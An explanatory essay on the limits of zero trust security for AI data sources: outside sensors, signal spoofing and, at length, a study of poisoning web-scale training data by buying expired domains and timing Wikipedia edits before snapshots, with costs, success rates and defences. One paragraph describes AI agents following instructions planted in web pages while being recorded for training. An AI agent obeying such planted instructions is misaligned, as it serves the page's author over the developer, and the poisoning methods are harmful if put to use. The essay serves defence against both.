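# Securing AI data sources that zero trust cannot cover: open training data and outside sensors

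## What does zero trust check, and where does data enter an AI system?

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that grants no access by default. Whenever a person, program or device asks to use something an organisation protects, the organisation checks the identity behind the request, the device it comes from and the permission it carries. But much of the data that AI systems depend on comes from places where no such check exists. Examples include photographs on strangers' websites, encyclopedia articles that anyone can edit, signals from satellites, and readings from weather stations that someone else runs. These come from outside sources, whose producers or physical surroundings the receiving organisation does not control. Protecting an AI system against false data from such sources requires other methods, including digital fingerprints of files, comparison between sources, and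 training methods that tolerate some bad examples.

### From the perimeter to zero trust

Organisations used to concentrate their defences at the edge of the network. A firewall stood between the internal network and the internet, and a user who logged in on the inside could reach a broad range of files and services. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account of why this stopped working and what replaced it. According to the paper, once attackers are past the perimeter, nothing hinders their further movement. An intruder with one clerk's stolen password might move from the clerk's computer to the payroll server, which security engineers call lateral movement. The edge had also become hard to locate, because a single enterprise may run several internal networks, remote offices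 and cloud services, with staff connecting from home on their own phones.

The alternative developed over several years. The US Department of Defense and its information systems agency published a plan called "black core" that shifted the focus of security from the perimeter to individual transactions. The Jericho Forum publicised a similar idea in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". Google built a large working version, BeyondCorp, in response to Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign that had reached Google's systems.

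Rose and colleagues start from the assumption that an attacker is already present, so that an organisation's own network deserves no more trust than anyone else's. They then describe zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" under that assumption. Their vocabulary is worth learning, because it fixes what the approach covers:

- A *subject* is whoever or whatever asks for access, usually a combination of a user, an application and a device.
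- A *resource* is anything the organisation protects. Data is the obvious case, but printers, computing power and remotely controlled machinery count too.
- *Least privilege* means that the subject gets only the rights the task needs, for instance to read a record but not to change or delete it.
- Access is *per session*. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another, and it lapses.

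A policy decision point evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point allows or blocks it. Rose and colleagues compare the pair to an airport security checkpoint. Everyone in the boarding area beyond it is trusted because they have passed through the checkpoint. Rose and colleagues call such an area an implicit trust zone. The checkpoint cannot apply any further policy to people who have already passed it, so the zone should be made as small as possible by moving the checks closer to the resource. In the airport, that would mean adding a check at each gate or at the aircraft door. Some zone always remains behind the last check, so the name "zero trust" is a slight exaggeration, and Rose and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be reduced but not eliminated.

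### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee wants to open the human resources database from a company laptop. In one common arrangement the enforcement point has two halves, a small program (an agent) on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. In NIST's *Architecture and Builds*, the sequence runs as follows:

1. The employee asks for the database, and the agent passes on the employee's identity and credentials.
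2. The enforcement point forwards these to the policy engine, which is the part of the decision point that makes the judgement.
3. The engine collects whatever else it needs: the employee's role and privileges, the laptop's software and security updates, the conditions for using this particular database, and perhaps reports of current threats.
4. The decision point returns its answer to the enforcement point, allow or deny.
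5. If the answer is allow, the enforcement point opens a session between the laptop and the database, and data begins to flow.

After that, the enforcement point periodically makes the employee log in again and checks the state of the laptop. The decision point can end the session if either check fails or if the employee tries to gain extra privileges. Ideally, the decision point would rule on every action. NIST concedes that this may cost too much, so most enforcement points apply standing rules and send only some cases back to the decision point.

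The engine did not check whether the record was correct. If the database returns the wrong salary for someone, every one of these checks gives the same result, because the employee is still the right person, on a healthy laptop, with permission to read the record.

The seven tenets in which Rose and colleagues sum up zero trust also govern access or inform decisions about it. An organisation should treat all its data sources and computing services as resources, secure all communication regardless of location, and grant access one session at a time. It should set access rules dynamically, monitor the condition of its devices, enforce authentication before every access, and collect information on its systems to improve those rules. The tenet on monitoring mentions "integrity", but only in relation to the organisation's own and associated equipment, such as whether a laptop runs approved, up-to-date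 software. Rose and colleagues also restrict the tenets to work inside an organisation or with its partners, which matters a good deal for AI data.

The concepts in the 2020 document are still largely current. Borchert, Howell and colleagues (2025) followed them in *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, working with 24 outside collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercially available products.

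### Where data enters an AI system

Two examples will serve throughout.

The first is an image model that a developer trains from a public list of web addresses, such as LAION-5B. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes LAION-5B as five billion entries, each pairing an image's address with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and maintainers of such lists do not distribute them, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from the original websites, often with a third-party tool. The maintainer records each address and caption at time *t*, and a particular developer downloads the image at a later time *t*′. The website can change between those times, even though the list stays fixed.

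Some collections avoid this gap by distributing snapshots, which are copies of changing content fixed at one moment. Wikipedia does this, as does Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web. A developer who downloads a snapshot gets the content itself, as it was when copied.

The second example is a forecasting or navigation system that relies on sensors or signals its operator does not own. A flood forecaster may read river gauges and weather stations that belong to other agencies. A ship's navigation computer may work out the ship's position from satellite signals. The operator owns the receiver, but not the satellites or the surroundings the signals travel through.

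The life of an AI system can be divided in several ways. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) uses two stages: training, in which a model learns from data, and deployment, in which it receives new data and produces results. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partner agencies, uses six, from planning to monitoring. This section uses the steps below because they make the data easier to follow.

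| Step | Image model | Sensor-fed system | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Website owners publish images; a maintainer lists addresses and captions | Other bodies' stations or satellites produce readings and signals | Outside parties |
| Ingestion | A download tool copies each image into the developer's storage | Readings arrive continuously | Control passes to the organisation |
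| Training | The model learns to connect images with words | The model learns from stored past readings | The organisation |
| Testing | The developer tries the model on images kept out of training | The operator compares forecasts or positions with known outcomes | The organisation |
| Operation | Users submit new images | Live readings drive each forecast or position | The organisation runs the system; outsiders still supply the input |
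| Retraining | The developer downloads new or replacement images | Recent readings join the training data | Outside parties until ingestion, then the organisation |

The important line in the table is ingestion, the step at which the organisation copies data from a source into its own storage or system. NSA and its partners place the acquirer's duty to guard data against unauthorised modification at this step, and they recommend a computing environment with a zero trust architecture for the work that follows. That makes sense because once the images are on the developer's own servers, they are a resource like any other, with an enforcement point in front of them. Before ingestion, they are on a very large number of servers belonging to other people. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a modern data repository is often just a list of labels and links, and that usually no single body controls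 all the data behind a large model. They say this challenges the classic idea of a corporate perimeter.

Ingestion also happens more than once. As the world changes, the data reaching a working system gradually stops resembling the data its model learned from. This is called data drift, and it can happen without an attacker, for example when a supplier switches a measurement from miles to kilometres. NSA and its partners treat drift as natural and expect operators to update their models regularly to keep them accurate. Each batch of new data or user feedback then needs to be verified again, to the same security standards as the original training data. The image developer may have to do this a few times a year, while the flood forecaster ingests new data with every reading and may have only minutes to judge it.

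### What can go wrong, in brief

*Data poisoning* means deliberately altering or adding data so that a model trained on it behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker only needs to influence some of the training data, and doesn't need access to the model or the developer's computers.

A *backdoor* is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch of pixels in a picture. On ordinary input, the model seems to work normally. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are unusual because the attacker must control both the training data, to install the behaviour, and later input, to trigger it.

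*Spoofing* means sending a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. It causes harm while the system is running, without altering the model or the computers. If the organisation stores the false readings and retrains on them, they can also distort the next version of the model.

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. A developer can check whether a downloaded image has changed by comparing its fingerprint with one the maintainer recorded earlier. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key approved exactly this data. NSA and its partners recommend that organisations sign original datasets and that whoever revises the data sign each revision.

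### Confidentiality and integrity

Much of everyday computer security concerns confidentiality, which means keeping data from people who should not see it. Integrity concerns whether someone has tampered with the data. In its list of data protections, NIST describes encryption as guarding mainly against unauthorised disclosure, and integrity measures as guarding against unauthorised modification.

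Confidentiality is mostly irrelevant for outside sources, because anyone can download a public list of images and anyone with a receiver can pick up a civilian navigation signal. Attackers may gain much more by changing such data than by reading it.

"Integrity", however, has a broad and a narrow sense that are easily confused. NSA and its partners use the definition in the US intelligence agencies' data lexicon, which broadly describes integrity as the degree to which people can trust data, given among other things its provenance, the record of where it came from and what was done to it. For data in transit, the same definition narrows to whether anything changed unexpectedly on the way. Vassilev and colleagues also apply the word to AI systems, whose integrity an attacker violates by making them perform badly at their intended task and give the results the attacker wants.

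Data that has integrity in the narrow sense can still lack it in the broad sense. For example, an attacker could put a misleading photograph on a website before the maintainer of a public list of image addresses visits it. The maintainer then adds the photograph's address to the list, and a thousand developers download exact copies of the poisoned image.

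## Why can zero trust not cover every data source?

The poisoned photograph got into a thousand training sets without anyone breaking into a system, and even a flawless zero trust system at every developer would not have stopped it, for three reasons. The developers had no authority over the website. Their enforcement points came too late to help, because the photograph was already misleading when it reached them. And checking identity and permission cannot establish whether what a picture or a reading seems to show is true.

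It is useful to treat authority, position and truth separately, because a measure that addresses one may not address the others. For instance, a contract with a weather agency gives a flood forecaster some say in how the agency handles its data, but it does not stop a gauge from giving a wrong reading.

### Authority: whose rules apply

Rose and colleagues limit their seven tenets to work within an organisation or with its partners. They exclude "anonymous public or consumer-facing business processes" because an organisation "cannot impose internal policies on external actors", such as customers or general internet users. For example, a bank can require its staff to use approved laptops, but it cannot require this of everyone who reads its website.

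The limit is, if anything, tighter for training data than in these examples, which concern people who want something from the organisation. A website visitor wants access, so the organisation can require a login. The owner of a photography website wants nothing from the developer of an image model and may not know that the developer exists. The roles are also reversed. In zero trust, a subject asks for a resource and the resource's owner decides whether to grant access. When the developer uses a tool to download a photograph, the developer is the subject and the website owner sets any access rules.

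Still, authority depends on relationships more than on ownership. Rose and colleagues say that an organisation may be able to apply some zero trust policies to outsiders who have a special relationship with it, such as registered customers or employees' dependents. Organisations can create such relationships, for example by signing a contract with a picture agency or paying a farmer to host a river gauge.

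An organisation can also refuse data from sources it does not control. The zero trust tenet on monitoring devices allows it to treat equipment it does not manage differently from its own, and even to deny that equipment every connection. But the organisation then loses whatever the source would have provided. A forecaster who rejects the only gauge upstream of a town gets no warning from there, and a developer who accepts pictures only from contracted suppliers has to do without most of the images on a list like LAION-5B.

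Zero trust systems rely partly on outside sources. Rose and colleagues describe a policy engine whose inputs include data that the enterprise neither controls nor creates, such as threat reports from outside services. If the engine denies a request because of such a report, it acts on information that the enterprise may be unable to confirm.

### Position: what happened before the check

An enforcement point sits at one place in the flow of data. It cannot control what happens to data after it passes that point, or what happened to incoming data before it arrived. An airport checkpoint can find a knife in a suitcase, but it cannot control who packed the suitcase or where it was left overnight.

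The usual remedy in zero trust is to move the check closer to the resource. For outside data, the check would have to move towards the source, into systems that the data's user has no authority over. The image developer, for example, cannot install a gateway in front of somebody else's web server.

An organisation can apply zero trust much more fully to equipment it owns. River gauges are an example of operational technology, meaning programmable systems that monitor or control something physical, such as pumps, power grids and building alarms. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four other departments and agencies, reports that most operational technology networks run without authentication or encryption. If an old device cannot use a secure protocol, the paper recommends wrapping its messages in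 a secure tunnel, so that a gateway outside the device handles encryption and authentication.

If the forecaster has a gateway sign the readings from an old gauge, nobody can alter them unnoticed from the gateway onwards, but somebody still can on the cable between the gauge and the gateway. A newer gauge that signs its own readings would protect the cable too. Signing still could not protect the stretch between the river and the gauge, because there is no message to sign yet.

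An organisation can also contain a risk it has decided to accept by choosing where to place a check. *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports an example that Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, head of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, described at a conference in November 2026. A corps commander may decide to share data at some risk because the battle demands speed. But data that travels back from the commander's area into the wider SIPRNet, the US military's network for secret information, has to cross a security appliance, because Stanton will not admit the commander's "dirty data". The appliance protects the wider network from the risk the commander has taken, but does not protect the commander, who is on the other side of it.

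### Truth: who sent it, and whether it is right

The second tenet of zero trust requires communication that protects confidentiality and integrity and authenticates the source. A message can meet all three requirements and still be false. For example, if weeds grow around the float of a river gauge and make its readings wrong, the gauge will still sign them.

An attacker can produce the same result on purpose by changing what the sensor perceives. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a National Academies study of how the US Air Force should test AI, points out that an adversary may alter the environment so that an AI component misclassifies an object, "without going through the traditional attack surface". An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can try to enter a system, affect it or extract data from it. Altering the environment causes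 no failed login for an access control system to report.

The committee's definition of AI corruption also covers accidents, such as heavy rain or fog distorting a sensor's input. The committee notes that dirt on a sensor, or even a software update, can gradually shift the data. A forecaster therefore needs a way to judge readings even if nobody is attacking.

Authentication can help a forecaster judge whether a reading is true. If a gauge has been accurate for ten years, knowing that a reading really came from it is a good reason to believe the reading. If the reading turns out to be wrong, the forecaster also knows which gauge to repair or drop.

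Some of the monitoring used with zero trust also checks content. CISA and its partners describe two methods for operational technology. One models normal behaviour statistically and flags departures from it, and the other defines the range of valid behaviour in advance. For networks without secure communication, they also suggest monitoring the timing of messages, since a device that transmits too often may be an impostor.

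Such checks work best on gross errors. If a river has banks six metres high, a reading of 40 metres would set off an alarm. A reading of 3.2 metres when the true level is 4.1 probably would not, and that error is more dangerous for a town waiting for a flood warning. Even a check for gross errors is hard to define for captions and articles, because sentences have no physical range.

### An exception, and a claim that seems to deny it

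The National Academies committee devotes a section of its chapter to zero trust, and two statements in it appear to conflict.

The committee accepts that zero trust may not suit some aspects of AI systems. It writes that the approach might not apply where the "sensor network and data collection infrastructure" lies outside the system's zero trust boundary, and gives open data used for training as an example. Later in the same section, it writes that zero trust, appropriately implemented across the life cycle of an AI system, "covers much, if not all, of the AI attack surface".

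The committee's stated scope resolves part of the conflict. After naming the exception, the committee limits the rest of its discussion to the parts of deployed systems that lie inside the boundary and suit zero trust. The later claim would then apply only inside the boundary, so open training data would not contradict it.

But the committee's reasons for the claim don't fully support it even inside the boundary. One reason is that protecting training and test data from supply chain attacks requires the same authentication and authorisation as access to the models. That is right if somebody alters a dataset in storage or in transit, but a legitimate contributor who submits a false example would pass the authentication.

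The other reason is that authenticating every element, including sensors and other inputs, largely deals with attacks on the deployed system. It works against a device that impersonates a sensor but not against camouflage in front of a genuine one. The committee writes earlier in the chapter that camouflage, concealment and deception remain possible "even with strong cyber defenses in place". It also describes what it calls an inherent trade-off in retraining. If a model learns from data collected during operations, an adversary who influenced those operations can gradually push the model in the adversary's favour.

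The two statements are consistent if the second is only about attacks that go through computers and networks. "If not all" is too strong for attacks that go through the physical world or through contributions that look honest.

The share of the attack surface that zero trust can cover will vary from system to system. The committee thinks that traditional cyber threats frequently outweigh the new threats specific to AI, which is plausible for an air force that runs its own aircraft, sensors and guarded networks. A model trained on photographs from millions of strangers has far more exposure that zero trust cannot cover. The committee also recommends applying the Pentagon's zero trust strategy to all of the Air Force's AI systems. This is consistent with zero trust not covering every data source, because it can be worth using in every system even if it fully protects none of them.

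### The case for moving the boundary

Advocates of zero trust can reply that the boundary can move, and that an organisation should bring outside sensors and suppliers inside it. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* extends authorisation to every user, device and application under the motto "never trust, always verify". *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies that motto to groups of language models that work together on vehicles and other devices away from the data centre. It proposes treating every user input and model output as potentially malicious and verifying it, even if it comes from a component that has passed earlier checks.

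For sensors, in practice, this means enrolment. The Pentagon's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025, sets out many of the steps for the US military's own equipment. The owner makes an inventory of devices. Each device that can hold a digital certificate receives one, so that other machines can verify its identity. The network blocks all unauthorised devices by default, and only authorised people may change the files that determine how a controller behaves. A stricter scheme would add attestation, in which a device proves what software it is running before anyone accepts its data.

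An organisation could ask much the same of its suppliers and partners. A contract could require a supplier to sign every delivery. Hospitals that train a diagnostic model together could register each participant and reject contributions from anyone else.

Enrolment removes the limit of authority for everyone who agrees to take part, and it moves the first check out to the device. It also makes attacks harder. Without authentication, one person at a keyboard might be able to invent readings for 200 gauges. With it, that person must steal keys, break into the gauges or visit many river sites. Advocates are right to call this a large gain, though enrolment does not prevent false readings caused by the weeds around the float.

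Zero trust is difficult to carry out even on equipment the organisation owns. CISA and its partners consider it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply office-style zero trust wholesale to operational technology. Much of this equipment runs continuously for decades, and interrupting it can cause physical harm. CISA and its partners also generally prefer signing messages to fully encrypting them, partly because an expired certificate will not halt operations if the messages are still readable.

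The Department of War makes similar concessions. If a device cannot hold certificates, its owner must mark it for retirement or document an exception. Owners also need an emergency "break-glass" procedure for returning to insecure protocols when a critical mission requires it. The department asks for safeguards against misuse because an attacker who can cause such an emergency might find the authentication switched off.

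Physical access is another problem, because the department designed its framework mainly to stop remote intruders. It warns that the controls may be insufficient if an adversary reaches the equipment in person, and gives the example of a drinking water system whose wells, tanks and pumps could be spread over a large, remote region. It recommends adding fences, locks, cameras and patrols to the digital measures. These protect the pumps and gauges, but operators can rarely secure a whole river in the same way.

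Liu and colleagues propose verifying every input, but this also cannot always establish whether an input is true. They call for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that something meets a specification. This could show that the system permits a command. But a specification for checking a reported river level would have to include the river's actual height, which the forecaster is trying to find out.

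US defence policy is moving towards wider coverage. The operational technology guidance contains 105 activities, 84 at the minimum level and 21 at an advanced one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance*. It excludes weapon systems, so it applies to a weapon's electricity supply but not to its internal targeting or firing systems. Resnick (2025), the Pentagon's zero trust chief, promised guidance for weapon systems "soon" in a set of slides, *Zero Trust Sprint Update*. DefenseScoop reported that a second version of the department's strategy would also cover weapon systems.

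The military services have until the end of fiscal 2027 (30 September 2027) to reach the minimum level. Stanton stressed that people still had to learn to operate these systems, and told the November conference that dropping one on a military command without training and expecting it to work "is a dream", as Harper reported. Old equipment also remains a concern. *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026) describes defence leaders working to secure legacy hardware in December 2026.

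This expansion covers more kinds of equipment, but the Department of War's guidance for operational technology is explicitly about equipment the department owns. Weapon systems would be a large addition, but they too have an owner who can give orders about them. The photography website and the civilian navigation signal would still not be covered.

A developer could not register everyone whose pictures are in a web-scale dataset. Such datasets are large because nobody had to register, and most of those people never agreed to supply a developer with anything. A developer could build a smaller collection from registered contributors and would then know whom to hold responsible for a bad picture. The smaller collection might work just as well for a system that inspects a company's own factory parts, but it would probably make a general image model much worse.

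### Seven sources compared

The table shows how the three limits apply to seven typical sources. "Authenticate" here means establishing who sent the data, and the last column shows whether the receiver can tell if the data is correct.

| Source | Who controls it | Can the receiver authenticate the sender? | Can the receiver check the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sensor on own site, such as a thermometer in a locked plant | The organisation controls both the device and its surroundings | Yes, if the device can hold a certificate; otherwise a gateway can vouch for the connection | Largely: staff can inspect it, recalibrate it or add a second instrument |
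| Own sensor in a hostile place, such as a gauge on an open river bank | The organisation controls the device; anyone nearby can affect the surroundings | Yes, until somebody with physical access takes the key or tampers with the device | Partly: implausible values stand out, and staff can visit occasionally |
| Partner's feed, such as another agency's weather stations | The partner, under an agreement | Yes for the partner; for each station only if the partner passes on station signatures | Partly: it depends on what the partner discloses and what else the receiver can measure |
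| Public broadcast signal, such as satellite navigation | The broadcaster controls the transmitter; nobody controls the whole path to the receiver | Only if the broadcaster signs the signal and the receiver can verify the signature | Partly: the receiver can compare it with other instruments |
| Fixed open dataset, distributed with its contents | A maintainer chose the contents; strangers usually made them | Yes for a maintainer who signs the files; usually not for the original authors | The receiver can confirm an exact copy if the maintainer published a hash; accuracy needs sampling |
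| List of web addresses | The maintainer controls the list; website owners control what the addresses return | Yes for a maintainer who signs the list; for each website, only whoever holds the domain name now | The receiver can detect changes if the maintainer recorded hashes; accuracy needs sampling |
| Live web crawl | Website owners and everyone who can edit their pages | The current holder of the domain name, but usually not the writer | Only by sampling, filtering or comparison; there may be no earlier copy |

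The two rows for the organisation's own sensors could describe identical devices with identical certificates, differing only in whether the devices are behind a locked door. Network security cannot replace that physical protection. An operator with a limited budget might improve a forecast's accuracy more by moving a gauge to a better site than by strengthening its cryptography.

A forecaster that uses a partner's feed relies on the partner's own checks. The forecaster authenticates the weather agency's server, but the agency may not authenticate its own stations. If it doesn't, somebody could inject a false reading at a station, and the agency would deliver it over a secure connection. NIST's tenets also cover work with partners, so the forecaster can reasonably ask how the agency secures its stations and write the answer into the agreement.

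An encrypted connection to a web address confirms that the server belongs to the current holder of the domain name, but it does not show that the same person held the name when the maintainer compiled the list.

Most real systems use sources from several rows of the table. One flood forecast might combine readings from a gauge in the agency's own compound, another on an open bank forty kilometres upstream, and a partner's rainfall figures. The operator therefore has to decide for each input, rather than for the system as a whole, whether zero trust covers it.

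Ingestion can hide these differences. Once the organisation copies everything into its own storage, a reading from the locked plant and a page from last night's crawl sit behind the same gateway, and the same employees have permission to use both. Unless somebody recorded each item's source on arrival, whoever trains the next model cannot treat them differently.

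## How can open training data be altered before it is collected?

Researchers who study data poisoning usually assume that an attacker can change some of the training data, then measure the resulting damage. In a paper published in 2023 and revised in 2024, Carlini and colleagues tested that assumption and found that an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could get altered data into a dataset that developers actually download. They described two ways to do this, neither of which requires breaking into anyone's computer. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, the attacker can take over some of the addresses after the maintainer has compiled the list, which they call split-view poisoning. If the dataset is a snapshot, the attacker can make a short-lived edit to a page just before it is copied, which they call frontrunning.

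### Buying a lapsed domain

The holder of a domain name rents it, and if they stop paying to renew it, anyone else can register it.

Suppose a maintainer adds the addresses of 300 pictures on a photographer's website to a public list. The photographer later retires and lets the domain lapse, and a stranger registers it and puts different pictures at the same addresses. Every developer who downloads from the list after that gets the stranger's pictures. This is called split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same addresses.

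The attacker doesn't have to know when anyone will download the dataset, because the false pictures stay in place for as long as the attacker pays for the domain. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the maintainer's list, but the list is public, so the attacker can look for captions that already suit the purpose and buy the domains that host their pictures.

Fraudsters were exploiting lapsed domains well before this. They bought domains that people and programs still trusted, such as those of defunct banks, and used them to steal data or spread malware.

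To find out how much of a dataset an attacker could buy, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain name in ten image datasets. They did this from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale, excluding names that resellers had already taken. The revised paper adds three datasets from 2023. The table gives a selection.

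| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
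| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% |

Older lists are generally more vulnerable because their domains have had longer to lapse. But on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought lapsed domains hosting 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the websites they collected first had disappeared by then.

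At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. That share of LAION-400M is about 40,000 pictures, and earlier laboratory attacks had succeeded with as little as 0.001% of a dataset.

To check whether developers still download the datasets from these lists rather than reuse copies they already have, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of the ten original datasets and logged every request for a year from August 2022. They returned only error messages, which download tools skip, so no dataset was harmed. About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other programs that had nothing to do with the datasets. The researchers therefore counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, with at least one from each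 of the six. At least half of the address's requests to their domains also had to be for that dataset. For CC-3M, these conditions cut the count from 2,401 internet addresses a month to 64.

That left more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, because the count excludes anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses or took only part of a list, which is how most developers use the billion-image collections. But some of the 800 may have come from students who never trained a model.

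About three quarters of the traffic appeared to come from a single free program, img2dataset, so changing that program could protect most people who download such lists.

### A thousand replaced pictures

Buying part of a dataset doesn't help an attacker unless the altered data affects the trained model. Earlier poisoning experiments on models trained on captioned images used about three million images and let the attacker write the captions too. A web-scale list is over a hundred times larger, and the attacker cannot change its captions. Either difference could have made the attack fail.

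Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an OpenCLIP model on the result. This type of model learns to match pictures with text, and can then pick the label that best fits a new picture from a given set. The researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to pictures on domains for sale, then replaced those pictures with copies of one unrelated picture. The attack succeeded if the trained model gave the unrelated picture the chosen label, which happened for six of the ten labels.

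In a second test, the researchers tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reject harmless pictures. They paired ten such pictures with captions that the dataset marked as unsafe, and the filter rejected 90% of the pictures.

The researchers replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Training such a model is expensive, so they ran all 20 attacks at once. The model saw about 20,000 replaced images in total (roughly 0.005% of the dataset). The domains for each set of ten targets would have cost no more than $1,000.

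Each attack changed the model's answer for one chosen picture, not for apples in general, and the 60% figure is rough because it comes from ten targets in a single training run. The attack was also easy to spot. Removing duplicate pictures before training might have eliminated nearly all of the thousand copies, though a real attacker would presumably take more care. Still, the trial shows that an attacker does not need to control the captions and that a dataset's size does not protect it.

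### Looking for signs of real use

Anyone could have carried out such an attack for years, so the researchers also looked for signs that someone had. They reasoned that both the owner and the pictures of an attacked domain should have changed since the dataset's release.

Carlini and colleagues had the original images for CC-3M, and they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. One domain showed both traces of an attack. It belonged to a squatter, someone who buys lapsed domain names to profit from them, and returned an advertisement in place of every picture. A stricter comparison, which catches any change to a file, found two more domains. Their registrations had lapsed, but each still had its original owner, who had only re-encoded the images. The researchers found no sign of an attack in LAION-400M either.

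The LAION-400M search is the weaker evidence. By August 2022, about 183 million of the dataset's 408 million pictures differed noticeably from the originals, and the changes affected 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers checked only a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes. Websites often change their pictures for ordinary reasons, so a careful attacker's thousand images would be very hard to find among the 183 million. The search would also have missed anyone who hacked a website instead of buying it, because the owner would be the same. A large-scale attack was therefore unlikely in 2022, but a small one could easily have escaped notice.

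### Editing just before a snapshot

Buying a domain after a snapshot is taken doesn't change the snapshot, so an attacker has to insert false content beforehand. On Wikipedia, volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a false edit made at a random time will usually be gone before the next snapshot.

Wikipedia forbids crawling of its live site and instead offers snapshots, which are made on a regular schedule. For the English edition, copying starts on the 1st and the 20th of each month and takes nearly a day. It goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, publishes the progress of the copying. Carlini and colleagues could therefore usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. They could only estimate the true copying times, which added up to half an hour of uncertainty on average, so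 they assumed that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the copying.

Wikipedia edits that volunteers eventually undo often last at least an hour. The researchers measured how long such edits lasted on English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. Volunteers undid half of them within about five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day.

The final estimate combines the two measurements. An edit can fail because it is made too late to be copied, or so early that a volunteer removes it first. The researchers deliberately made the attacker's task hard by counting an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest moment the article could have been copied and survived until the latest such moment. With the best choice of timing, the chance of success under these rules averaged 6.5% across all articles.

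This figure is the share of Wikipedia articles that would carry a false edit into the snapshot if somebody edited every article once. People often quote it as the share that an attacker could poison, which overlooks Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its blocks on abusive users. For a single article, an attacker has an average chance of about one in fifteen per attempt. The attacker can try again at the next snapshot, and the odds are better for articles that few people watch. The researchers calculated the figure without editing Wikipedia, which they thought would be unethical. Once a false edit is in a snapshot, correcting the live article does not fix the copies that developers have already downloaded.

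Of the 35 non-English Wikipedia editions that the researchers analysed, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimated share of an edition that could be poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when each article will be copied. Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text. In English, Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and much more varied collection.

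### Crawling the live web

Both attacks exploit a gap between the version of the data that somebody has examined, or soon will, and the version that the developer receives. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose remedies meant to close this gap, using hashes for lists and random or delayed copying for snapshots.

A general crawl of the web has no such gap to close. When a crawler reaches a page for the first time, it has no original version to compare it with. An earlier copy is of limited help because a page can legitimately change completely overnight. The wider web also has no equivalent of Wikipedia's volunteers to notice and remove false statements. Common Crawl's snapshots have the same problems because nobody has reviewed the pages in them. Carlini and colleagues call any notion of which domains to trust "ad-hoc at best" and leave the general problem to future work.

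This makes the attacker's job simpler. Someone who owns a website can publish false content and leave it there until a crawler collects it, without having to buy someone else's domain or work out when to publish. Getting enough of the content past any filters the developer uses is still difficult.

Outsiders can also alter some newer training data while it is being recorded. Developers record AI agents carrying out tasks on live websites, then train other models on the recordings. If a page contains instructions meant for the agent and the agent follows them, the recording includes actions that the page's author chose, even though the developer made the recording on its own machines.

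### Have maintainers closed the gap?

When the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper by Carlini and colleagues, its reviewers objected that the main attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing and so exposes no fundamental flaw. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The two sides hardly disagree on the facts. Engineers have long known how to detect a changed file, so the practical question is whether dataset maintainers and developers will start checking for changes.

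The researchers contacted the maintainers of every dataset in the original study. By the time of the revision, six datasets came with hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to img2dataset to check the hashes during download. Wikimedia acknowledged the problem with its snapshots.

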